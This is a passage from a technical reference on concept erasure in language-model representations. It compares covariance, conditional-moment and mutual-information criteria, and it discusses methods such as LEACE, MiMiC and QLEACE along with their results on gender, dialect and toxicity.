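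They then tested this on the biographies, after removing gender from BERT vectors with RLACE. Classifiers trained to tell two occupations apart leaked much less about gender than the original vectors contained. For the multiclass test, they trained the intermediate classifier adversarially, so that its labels would reveal as much about gender as possible, and 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. These labels have nothing to do with occupations, so the experiment shows how much a multiclass classifier can leak, and an ordinary occupation classifier may leak far less. But a language model's last layer feeds a softmax over tens of thousands of words, so the result does undermine the common argument that this layer cannot use a linearly erased concept because it is linear.

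## Conditional moments: from equal class means to independence

Covariance did not detect the dependence in either earlier example, although the concept $Z$ is correlated with $R^2$ in (a) and with $R_1R_2$ in (b). We can therefore strengthen the criterion by requiring zero covariance between $Z$ and more functions of $R$. How many functions we need depends on the distinction between two conditions that look almost the same.

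### Two directions of conditional mean independence

The *conditional mean* $\mathbb{E}[R \mid Z]$ is the average of $R$ among inputs with a given value of $Z$, and $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$ is the average of $Z$ among inputs with a given value of $R$. Either can be constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid Z] = \mathbb{E}[R] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z \mid R] = \mathbb{E}[Z].$$

The first equation requires only that every class have the same average vector. LEACE achieves this condition, which is equivalent to linear guardedness.

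The second equation is much stronger when $Z$ is one-hot. The average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so $\mathbb{E}[Z_j \mid R] = P(Z=j \mid R)$, and the equation becomes

$$P(Z=j \mid R) = P(Z=j) \quad \text{for every class } j.$$

Seeing $R$ then leaves the probability of each class unchanged, so $R$ and $Z$ are independent. In the earlier example, where $R$ is 0 if $Z=1$ and ±1 if $Z=0$, the first equation holds because both classes average 0. The second fails because $R$ determines $Z$ exactly: $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$ is 1 at $R=0$ and 0 at $R=\pm1$.

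For a continuous concept such as age, the second equation no longer implies independence. In the earlier example, $R$ is Gaussian and $Z = eR$, where $e$ is an independent random sign. $R$ and $Z$ are dependent, but $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R] = R\,\mathbb{E}[e] = 0$ for every $R$. If $Z$ is a person's age minus the average age, we can tell from $R$ that someone is 25 years from the average, but not whether they are older or younger. No predictor of age from $R$ has a lower expected squared error than the best constant guess, yet a probe could separate the middle-aged from everyone else. Using age bands as classes avoids the problem, because the label is then one-hot and the equation implies that $R$ is independent of the band.

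For continuous variables, too, neither equation implies the other. Suppose $R$ is symmetric about zero and $Z = R^2$. Then $R$ is equally likely to be $\sqrt{Z}$ or $-\sqrt{Z}$ given $Z$, so $\mathbb{E}[R \mid Z] = 0$. But $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R] = R^2$, which varies with $R$ and predicts $Z$ exactly. Swapping the names of the variables gives an example where only the other equation holds. Either equation alone implies zero covariance, so zero covariance doesn't determine which of them holds, if any.

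### Test functions

A *test function* $h$ turns the vector $R$ into a single number. The second equation holds exactly when no bounded test function has any covariance with $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R] = \mathbb{E}[Z] \iff \mathrm{Cov}(h(R), Z) = 0 \text{ for every bounded } h.$$

To prove this, take one entry of $Z$ at a time and write $m(R) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$. Averaging first over inputs with the same $R$ gives

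$$\mathrm{Cov}(h(R), Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(R)\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(R)\,(m(R) - \mathbb{E}[Z])\big].$$

If $m(R)$ always equals $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, the right-hand side is zero for every $h$. For the converse, let $h$ be +1 where $m(R)$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, −1 where it is smaller and 0 where they are equal. The covariance is then $\mathbb{E}\,|m(R) - \mathbb{E}[Z]|$. Because this is an average of nonnegative numbers, it is zero only if $m(R) = \mathbb{E}[Z]$ with probability 1.

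The link to independence is more direct for class labels. Let $h$ be 1 when $R$ falls in some region $B$ and 0 otherwise. Its covariance with $Z_j$ is $P(R \in B, Z=j) - P(R \in B)\,P(Z=j)$. This covariance is zero for every region $B$ and class $j$ exactly when $R$ and $Z$ are independent.

Nobody can check every bounded function, but smaller collections suffice. The econometrician Herman Bierens proved in 1982 that the waves $\cos(t\cdot R)$ and $\sin(t\cdot R)$, for all frequency vectors $t$, are enough. The reason is that if $m(R) - \mathbb{E}[Z]$ has no component at any frequency, it must be zero. In 2014 the statisticians Xiaofeng Shao and Jingsi Zhang combined the squared covariances at all frequencies into one number, the martingale difference divergence. With suitable weights on the frequencies, it simplifies to

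$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])(Z' - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\lVert R - R'\rVert\big],$$

where $(R', Z')$ is a second, independent draw. It is zero exactly when $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R] = \mathbb{E}[Z]$ (given finite moments), and their martingale difference correlation rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. In the example with equal means and different spreads, two inputs with different labels are always at distance 1. Two inputs with $Z=1$ are at distance 0, and two with $Z=0$ are at distance 1 on average. The labels differ half the time, so the expectation is $-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + 0 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac1{16}$, and the divergence is 1/16 although the covariance is zero.

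Restricting $h$ to a smaller family gives a weaker criterion, so the criteria fall into an order:

| Allowed test functions | What zero covariance with a one-hot $Z$ requires |
|---|---|
| Linear | Equal class means |
| Polynomials of degree 2 | Equal class means and covariance matrices |
| Polynomials of degree $N$ | Equal class moments up to order $N$ |
| All bounded functions | Independence |

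A *moment* of order $n$ is the average of a product of $n$ coordinates, with repeats allowed. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that the polynomial rows correspond to probes, as the linear row does. If every class has the same moments up to order $N$, no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss, and the converse holds for cross-entropy. The proof is nearly the same as for linear guardedness, because a quadratic predictor in $R$ is linear in a longer vector that lists the coordinates of $R$ and all their pairwise products, including squares.

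That vector grows quickly. BERT's 768 coordinates have 295,296 distinct products of two and about 76 million products of three. Bias in Bios has fewer than 400,000 biographies, so even the second moments are hard to estimate well. The third moments far outnumber the biographies.

Zero covariance implies independence even if $h$ is restricted to thresholds on a linear score, equal to 1 when $a\cdot R > c$ and 0 otherwise. If all such functions have zero covariance with $Z$, every linear score has the same distribution in every class. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, $R$ then has the same distribution in every class too, so $R$ and $Z$ are independent. An eraser that removed all covariance between linear thresholds and $Z$ would therefore leave nonlinear probes no information about $Z$ either. Linear guardedness is weaker because it only requires each linear score to have the same mean in every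 class.

These two ideas differ widely in the earlier example, where $Z$ records whether the number of −1s is even or odd. With 20 signs, every moment up to order 19 agrees between the classes, so a polynomial needs degree 20 to help. But a single threshold on the sum of the signs, placed near the middle, predicts $Z$ with 58.8% accuracy.

### Correlation ratio and maximal correlation

These criteria can also measure how much dependence remains, by asking how strongly the best test function correlates with the concept. For a single number $Z$, such as the "male" entry of the gender label, the *correlation ratio* $\eta$ is defined by

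$$\eta^2(Z \mid R) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R])}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance of $Z$ that the best predictor from $R$ explains. It is 0 when $m(R) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$ is constant and 1 when $R$ determines $Z$. No test function $h(R)$ correlates with $Z$ more strongly than $\eta$. The covariance of $h(R)$ with $Z$ equals its covariance with $m(R)$, which is at most the product of the standard deviations of $h(R)$ and $m(R)$. Dividing by the standard deviations of $h(R)$ and $Z$ shows that the correlation is at most $\eta$, with equality when $h = m$.

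The correlation ratio also limits every probe. Suppose two classes are equally common, and let $m(R)$ be the probability of class 1 given $R$. The best possible probe guesses the likelier class and is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}\,|m(R) - \tfrac12|$. The standard deviation of $m(R)$ is $\eta/2$, and the average absolute deviation can't exceed the standard deviation. Since $|m(R) - \tfrac12|$ is never more than ½, there is a lower limit too:

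$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta^2 \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta.$$

The 88% accuracy for dialect on the unedited tweet vectors thus implies an $\eta$ of at least 0.76. An eraser would need to reduce $\eta$ to 0.02 to guarantee that no probe exceeds 51% accuracy.

If we also allow functions of the concept, we get the *maximal correlation*, the supremum of the correlation between $h(R)$ and $g(Z)$ over all functions $h$ and $g$. It is zero exactly when $R$ and $Z$ are independent, even for continuous $Z$. With two classes it equals $\eta(Z \mid R)$, because every function of a binary label is a linear function of it. The table compares the measures on the examples so far, using a standard normal variable wherever an example needs a continuous one.

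| Example | Correlation | $\eta(R \mid Z)$ | $\eta(Z \mid R)$ | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R=0$ if $Z=1$, $R=\pm1$ if $Z=0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $Z = R^2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $R = Z^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Z = eR$, $e$ a random sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With many classes, maximal correlation can be very high even when $R$ leaks little about the concept. For example, if the concept were occupation, and $R$ identified the 1,406 rappers in Bias in Bios but revealed nothing else about anyone's occupation, the maximal correlation would be 1. Both measures are also hard to compute, because they are defined by the best function, and finding that function in 768 dimensions is as hard as training the best possible probe.

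### Why no finite number of moments is enough

Classes that agree in any given number of moments can still be perfectly distinguishable. Using polynomials to match means, then covariances, then third moments therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining leak is small, whatever order one stops at.

Let $R$ be a standard normal variable in the first class and +1 or −1 with equal probability in the second. In both classes $R$ has mean 0, second moment 1 and third moment 0, so no polynomial predictor of degree three or less beats a constant under a convex loss. The moments first differ at the fourth, which is 3 in the first class and 1 in the second. But a probe that checks whether $|R| = 1$ is always right, because a normal variable equals exactly +1 or −1 with probability zero. Even a single threshold just below 1 is right 67% of the time when the classes are equally common, because $R$ exceeds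 it half the time in the second class and only about 16% of the time in the first.

Matching more moments doesn't remove the problem. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as the standard normal, but its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. In general, a distribution on $n$ well-chosen points can match the first $2n-1$ moments of the normal distribution, and a probe can always distinguish isolated points from a continuous distribution.

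Sometimes even all the moments together don't fix a distribution. The standard case is the *lognormal* variable $R = e^Y$, with $Y$ standard normal. Let $f$ be its density, and give the second class the density $f(x)\,(1 + \sin(2\pi \ln x))$. The difference between the $n$th moments of the two classes is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{ny}\,\varphi(y)\sin(2\pi y)\,dy = e^{n^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(u)\sin(2\pi u)\,du = 0,$$

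where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The first step substitutes $y = u + n$, which leaves the sine unchanged because $n$ is a whole number. The last integral is zero because its positive and negative halves cancel. So every moment agrees, and no polynomial of any degree helps. A probe that checks the sign of $\sin(2\pi \ln R)$ is nevertheless right 66% of the time.

This can't happen if $R$ is bounded. By a theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. If two classes agree in every moment, they agree in the average of every polynomial, and therefore of every continuous function, so they have the same distribution. This argument fails for the lognormal variable because high powers of its rare, enormous values dominate the moments. Computers only store numbers up to some maximum, so the vectors they store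 are bounded. The lognormal case therefore matters little in practice, but the number of moments is still a concern.

### Matching means and covariances

Several methods match only the first two moments. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derive two maps that change one class (the source) to match the statistics of the other (the target) and leave the target class alone. They designed the maps for *steering*, or pushing a model's vectors towards a chosen value of a concept, for example from toxic to non-toxic. The maps also work as erasers because they give the two classes the same statistics.

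If only the means must match, the smallest change in mean squared distance adds the same vector $\mu_t - \mu_s$ to every source vector, where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the source and target means. This justifies the common practice of steering with a difference of means. If the covariance matrices $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ must match too, the best affine map is

$$r(x) = \mu_t + W(x - \mu_s), \qquad W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}.$$

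Singh and colleagues call this method MiMiC, for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. Since $W\Sigma_sW = \Sigma_t$, the transformed points have the target covariance. In one dimension, $W$ is the target standard deviation divided by the source standard deviation. If men average 2 with standard deviation 1 and women average 1 with standard deviation 2, a man at 3 stays at $1 + 2\times(3-2) = 3$ and a man at 1 moves to −1.

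A classic result in *optimal transport* is that the same formula turns one Gaussian distribution into another with the smallest average squared distance moved. If both classes were Gaussian, MiMiC would therefore produce identical distributions and full independence. *MidSteer* (2026) treats the method as distribution matching under Gaussian assumptions. If the two covariance matrices are equal, $W$ is the identity and the map reduces to a translation. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that steering with a difference of means implicitly assumes equal covariances.

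MiMiC also removes a kind of clustering that can remain when the class means are equal, where vectors of the same gender are closer together than vectors of different genders. For two independent draws, the mean squared distance within the source class is $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ sums the variances of the coordinates. Between the classes it is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t + \lVert\mu_s - \mu_t\rVert^2$. MiMiC makes these distances equal, but so would matching only the means and total variances, so equal average distances are weak evidence of erasure. Testing actual neighbours is more informative. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which Singh and colleagues take as the chance level.

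They then trained a logistic regression to predict occupation from the edited vectors. The gap is the same measure of gender bias as in the LEACE experiment on these biographies.

| | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama 2 7B gap | Llama 2 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
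| Mean matching | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching covariances reduced the gap in all three models and lowered accuracy by about one point, while matching means alone did little to reduce it in BERT and Llama 2. This fits the theory, because a classifier's decisions depend on the spread of scores as well as their average. In a second experiment, on tweets, the two maps reduced bias about equally. The loss of sentiment accuracy depended on how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated in the data. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% when they were unrelated, but to 63.5% when 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive.

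The advantage of MiMiC depends on retraining the classifier. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) steered BERT's vectors for women towards those for men, then passed the results to an occupation classifier trained on unedited vectors. The gap was 0.109 with 78.2% accuracy after mean matching, and 0.154 with 74.0% accuracy after MiMiC. Two larger models showed the same pattern. MiMiC stretches and rotates the source class, so a classifier trained on the unedited vectors makes more mistakes on it.

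### Quadratic LEACE

MiMiC moves one class all the way to the other. Quirke and Belrose instead move every class to a compromise, in a method called QLEACE. The common mean is the weighted average of the class means. The common covariance matrix $S$ solves

$$S = \sum_j P(Z=j)\,\big(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_j\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2},$$

which they compute by repeated substitution. Each class then gets its own affine map, of the same form as MiMiC's. No other maps, even nonlinear ones, give the classes a common mean and covariance with a smaller average squared movement. In one dimension the common standard deviation is the weighted average of the class standard deviations. With equally many men and women in the example above, both groups end up with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The average squared movement is 0.5, against 1 for MiMiC.

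Both methods require the class label of each input, whereas the eraser defined at the start of this reference takes only $X$. Applying the same affine map $x \mapsto Mx + c$ to every input would avoid this, but such a map usually has to discard much of the input. For two classes with covariance difference $D = \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$, it equalises the covariances exactly when $MDM^\top = 0$. If one class has the larger variance in every direction, the only solution is $M = 0$. Otherwise, some directions can be kept. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 2 and 1 in one class, and 1 and 2 in the other, their sum has variance 3 in both. In general, the rank of $M$ is at most the number of zero eigenvalues of $D$ plus the number of positive or negative eigenvalues, whichever is smaller. With 768 coordinates and no zero eigenvalues, at most 384 dimensions remain.

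Using the label can also add information about the class to the vectors. Suppose $R$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability in class A, and −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability in class B. Before editing, the best probe predicts A whenever $|R| = 1$ and is right 75% of the time. QLEACE gives both classes a standard deviation of 1.29, the average of 1 and 1.58. This moves class A to ±1.29 and class B to ±0.82 and ±1.63. The means and variances now match, but the classes no longer share any values, so a probe can be right every time. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only functions of $X$, and this map is a function of $X$ and $Z$. The maps can add information because they leave higher moments unmatched. If they made the entire distributions equal, the vectors would be independent of the class even though the maps used the label.

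Quirke and Belrose observed this effect in practice, and call it backfiring. They erased the class of the pictured object from small images and trained networks on the edited images to predict it. They measured difficulty by *description length*, the area under a curve of loss against the number of training images, so higher values mean slower learning. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, with each pixel value scaled to mean 0 and variance 1:

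| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |

QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks, as intended. But ConvNeXt, a modern image network, learned the classes far faster from the edited images than from the originals. For Swin and ConvNeXt, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. On another image collection, QLEACE also made learning easier for fully connected networks with two or three layers, so the effect doesn't require a strong architecture.

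ALF-QLEACE, the label-free approximation, applies LEACE and then repeatedly deletes the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average. It applies one map to every input, so it can't add information, but it leaves part of the quadratic signal in place. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing high-variance directions makes the images easier to learn from, but their check of this was inconclusive. They advise caution with all known quadratic methods and describe LEACE as reliable for slowing learning. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, still use a similar rank-2 projection before nonlinear erasure.

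### How much toxicity can a fresh probe recover?

A test from October 2026 is relevant to whether matching two moments works better than matching one, but its result may be less clear than it first appears. Simai and colleagues took equal numbers of prompts labelled toxic and non-toxic and recorded the language model Qwen2.5-7B's last-layer vector at the final word of each. They steered these vectors with several methods and trained new probes to recover the original labels. They then repeated the test after applying the inverse of each method's map.

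| | Accuracy after steering | After inverting the map |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.8% | – |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% |

Chance is 50%. Knowing only which of 20 topics a prompt belongs to gives 71.4%, so an eraser that preserves topic can't get below that. A closer look at the numbers supports neither the apparent conclusion that mean matching made matters worse nor the one that MiMiC removed everything about toxicity except what the topic reveals.

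Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the accuracy a probe can reach, because the probe can adjust its offset to compensate. If mean matching had shifted all states equally, accuracy would have stayed near 86.8%. Instead it rose to 99.2%, which implies that mean matching used the labels to shift toxic and non-toxic states differently. The shift then adds class information to each vector, much as the rescaling did in the example with classes A and B. We can infer little from this result about label-free erasers such as LEACE, which equalise the means without adding information.

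The last column supports this reading. If each state had been inverted with its own map, the original vectors would have been recovered and the probe would have scored the original 86.8%. For mean matching the score stayed at 99.2%, so the inversion probably applied a single map to all states. If so, 71.3% underestimates the leak for MiMiC, because a probe could apply the same inverse first and reach 84.9% on the steered vectors, almost as much as before steering. The first probe probably did worse because $W$ shrinks some directions so much that ordinary training has trouble using them.

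How to interpret the 99.2% also depends on whether the non-toxic states moved. In Singh and colleagues' definition, only the source class moves, and the class means are equal afterwards. If each state instead moved towards the opposite class, the two means swapped, and the 99.2% would not test equal means. The reported accuracies are consistent with either design.

A second test, on gender in Llama 2 7B, gave no evidence that matching covariances hides a concept. Newly trained probes recovered the original gender from 78.1% of unedited states, 93.8% of states after mean matching, and 89.1% after MiMiC.

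Singh and colleagues' own experiments on the biographies avoided part of this problem by using a small neural network to predict gender from the vector, with 96.8% accuracy, and giving the maps that prediction instead of the true gender. The edited vector is then a function of $X$ alone, so it can't contain more information about gender than $X$ did. It can still make that information easier to read, since the shift may reveal what the network predicted. The guarantee of equal means and covariances also becomes approximate, because about 3% of the biographies are treated as the wrong class.

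## Mutual information as a measure of what remains

Moment conditions compare the classes one statistic at a time, so a probe may still exploit a difference that nobody checked. Mutual information measures all the remaining dependence as a single number. For a class label, it is zero exactly when every test function has the same mean in each class. But when some dependence remains, mutual information weights it differently than moment conditions do, and it doesn't account for how hard that dependence is to exploit.

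### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of the concept is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_j P(Z=j)\,\log_2 P(Z=j).$$

It is 0 bits if one class has probability 1, 1 bit for a fair coin flip, and $\log_2 k$ bits for $k$ equally common classes. For gender in Bias in Bios it is 0.996 bits. The *conditional entropy* $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average for someone who sees $R$. To compute it, take the entropy of the probabilities $P(Z=j \mid R)$ at each value of $R$, then average over $R$. Mutual information is the difference:

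$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R).$$

In example (a), $Z$ is a fair coin flip, and $R$ is 0 if $Z=1$ and ±1 if $Z=0$. The entropy of $Z$ is 1 bit. Knowing $R$ removes all uncertainty about $Z$, so the mutual information is also 1 bit, although the covariance is zero. In example (b), where $Z$ indicates whether two signs agree, the mutual information is again 1 bit.

For two jointly Gaussian variables, the entropies come from densities. A Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. If the correlation is $\rho$, seeing $R$ reduces the variance of $Z$ from $\sigma^2$ to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, so

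$$I(R;Z) = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

A correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits of mutual information, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 1.20 bits. Mutual information grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, because specifying a real number exactly can take infinitely many digits. If $Z$ is a class label, mutual information can't exceed its entropy $H(Z)$.

A probe's accuracy sets a lower limit on the mutual information. By Fano's inequality, if a probe for a two-class concept is wrong with probability $e$, then $H(Z \mid R)$ is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. The 99.4% accuracy for gender on unedited BERT vectors implies that they contain at least 0.94 of the 0.996 bits of information about gender. The 88% accuracy for dialect on the tweet vectors implies at least 0.47 of 1 bit.

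### Independence and invertible maps

Mutual information also has the form

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j P(Z=j \mid R)\,\log\frac{P(Z=j \mid R)}{P(Z=j)}\right].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the class probabilities after and before seeing $R$. Write $p_j$ for the first and $q_j$ for the second. Since $-\log$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

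$$\sum_j p_j\left(-\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}\right) \ge -\log\sum_j q_j = 0.$$

Equality requires the ratio $q_j/p_j$ to be the same for every class, which means that $p_j = q_j$. So the mutual information is zero only if $Z$ and $R$ are independent, meaning that, with probability 1, $P(Z=j \mid R) = P(Z=j)$ for every class $j$.

Invertible changes of $R$ leave mutual information unchanged. If $R' = g(R)$, the data processing inequality gives $I(R';Z) \le I(R;Z)$. If $g$ has an inverse, $R$ is also a function of $R'$, so the opposite inequality holds too. An eraser therefore can't reduce mutual information by rotating, stretching or scrambling vectors reversibly. It has to merge inputs that have different class probabilities, or add noise. Covariance, however, can change under an invertible map. In example (a), replacing $R$ with $e^R$ changes the class means from 0 and 0 to 1 and 1.54, so linear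 guardedness is lost even though taking the logarithm recovers $R$.

### Comparison with conditional moments

For a one-hot $Z$, the natural measure of how far $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$ is from constant is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[Z \mid R] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\sum_j \big(P(Z=j \mid R) - P(Z=j)\big)^2.$$

$D$ is the amount by which seeing $R$ lowers the squared error of the best prediction of $Z$. Mutual information is the amount by which it lowers the best predictor's cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, which measure information in *nats* (1 nat is 1.44 bits), they satisfy

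$$D \;\le\; I(R;Z) \;\le\; \frac{D}{\min_j P(Z=j)}.$$

**The lower bound.** Fix a value of $R$ and let $d_j = p_j - q_j$. Pinsker's inequality bounds the KL divergence below by $\tfrac12\big(\sum_j |d_j|\big)^2$. The differences $d_j$ sum to zero, so the positive ones sum to some $a$ and the negative ones to $-a$, which gives $\sum_j |d_j| = 2a$. The squares of nonnegative numbers sum to at most the square of their sum. Applying this to the absolute values in each group gives $\sum_j d_j^2 \le 2a^2$. The divergence is therefore at least $\tfrac12(2a)^2 = 2a^2 \ge \sum_j d_j^2$. Averaging over $R$ gives $I(R;Z) \ge D$.

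**The upper bound.** Since $\ln t \le t - 1$,

$$\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j} \;\le\; \sum_j p_j\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j} - 1\right) = \sum_j \frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{q_j} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j d_j^2}{\min_j q_j}.$$

The middle expression is the chi-squared divergence. Averaging over $R$ gives the bound.

In example (a), conditioning on $R$ changes the class probabilities from (½, ½) to (1, 0) or (0, 1), so $D = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$. The mutual information is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, and the upper bound is $0.5/0.5 = 1$.

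So for a class label, one criterion is zero exactly when the other is. The two also stay close if the classes are balanced. The bounds differ by a factor of 2 for dialect in DIAL and 2.2 for gender in the biographies. If the concept were occupation, the factor would be 283, because rappers make up so little of the data.

Within these limits, the two measures can rank partial leaks differently. Suppose two classes are equally common. One eraser leaves each person with a 60% or 40% probability of being in the first class. Another leaves the class of 4% of people certain and everyone else's probability at 50%.

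| | Slight leak for everyone | Full leak for 4% |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mutual information | 0.029 bits | 0.040 bits |
| Best probe accuracy | 60% | 52% |

The two erasers are equal on $D$, but the second is worse on mutual information and the first is worse on probe accuracy. Both have a correlation ratio of 0.2, and their accuracies are the two extremes that this ratio allows. No single measure is right for every purpose, because an employer concerned with average bias would prefer the second eraser, while the people in the exposed 4% would prefer the first.

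Because mutual information is an average, keeping it small doesn't protect each individual. In *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022) therefore also study constraints that must hold for every released value. If, for every value of $R$, the absolute changes in the class probabilities after seeing it sum to at most $\varepsilon$, then the mutual information is at most $\varepsilon^2/\min_j P(Z=j)$ nats. Conversely, a mutual information of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that this sum at a value $r$, multiplied by the probability of $r$, is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so a rare value may still identify someone's class completely.

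Mutual information does limit the average performance of every probe. With two equally common classes, the lower bound on $I$ and the earlier argument about the correlation ratio imply that no probe is right more often than $\tfrac12 + \sqrt{I/2}$, with $I$ in nats. For this bound to guarantee an accuracy of at most 51%, $I$ must be 0.0002 nats or less, which is hard to verify from samples.

### Information that is hard to extract

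The main objection to mutual information is that it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. Unlimited computation could decrypt them, so they have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, although in practice nobody can read them. With a public-key scheme such as RSA, the plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with any label, because encryption is invertible and mutual information is unchanged by invertible maps.

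In the earlier example with an even or odd number of −1s, the mutual information is 1 bit whether there are two signs or a thousand. An erasure method that minimises mutual information would therefore treat the two cases alike. With a thousand signs, it might destroy useful content to remove a signal that no later layer could read.

Xu and colleagues' solution is to restrict the observer. A *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of models $f$ that output class probabilities, either from $R$ or from no input, written $\varnothing$. The family must allow its models to ignore the input: if some model can output a given set of probabilities, another must output them for every input. *Usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is then

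$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Z)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Z)\big].$$

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy without $R$, and the second is the lowest with it. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if $R$ and $Z$ are independent. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, it equals mutual information, because a model's cross-entropy splits into two parts:

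$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Z)\big] = H(Z \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z \mid R)\,\Vert\, f[R]\big)\big].$$

The second part is zero for the true conditional probabilities. For a smaller family that can still output the class proportions, usable information equals mutual information minus the smallest value of the second part within that family. In example (a), logistic regression on $R$ extracts 0 bits, while logistic regression on $R^2$ can get arbitrarily close to the full 1 bit.

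In this framework, the covariance criterion, the conditional-moment criterion and mutual information differ only in which predictions $\mathcal{V}$ allows. Xu and colleagues show that if $\mathcal{V}$ contains Gaussian predictions with a fixed variance and a mean that is linear in $R$, usable information is the variance that linear regression explains. This is zero exactly when all covariances are zero. If the mean can be any function of $R$, the same calculation gives $D$.

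Usable information also depends on direction. In example (a), these Gaussian predictions with any mean function give 0.5 nats of usable information from $R$ to $Z$. They give none from $Z$ to $R$, because $R$ has mean 0 in both classes. Cryptography relies on more extreme cases, using functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

### The costs of restricting the observer

A low value shows only that the chosen family can extract little information. Xu and colleagues tested this on three standard fairness datasets. They trained representations so that one family of neural networks could not predict a sensitive attribute, then tried other families on the same representations. Each family usually extracted the least from representations trained against it and more from those trained against other families, so the training had blocked particular families without removing the attribute.

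Processing can also increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and squaring $R$ in example (a) raises the amount available to logistic regression from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage because it explains why a network's later layers can be more useful than its raw input even though they contain no more Shannon information. It is a problem for erasure because the argument for independence relied on the data processing inequality to show that later layers can't recover the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this inequality fails in general for usable information, which is why a four-class softmax could recover a linearly guarded concept.

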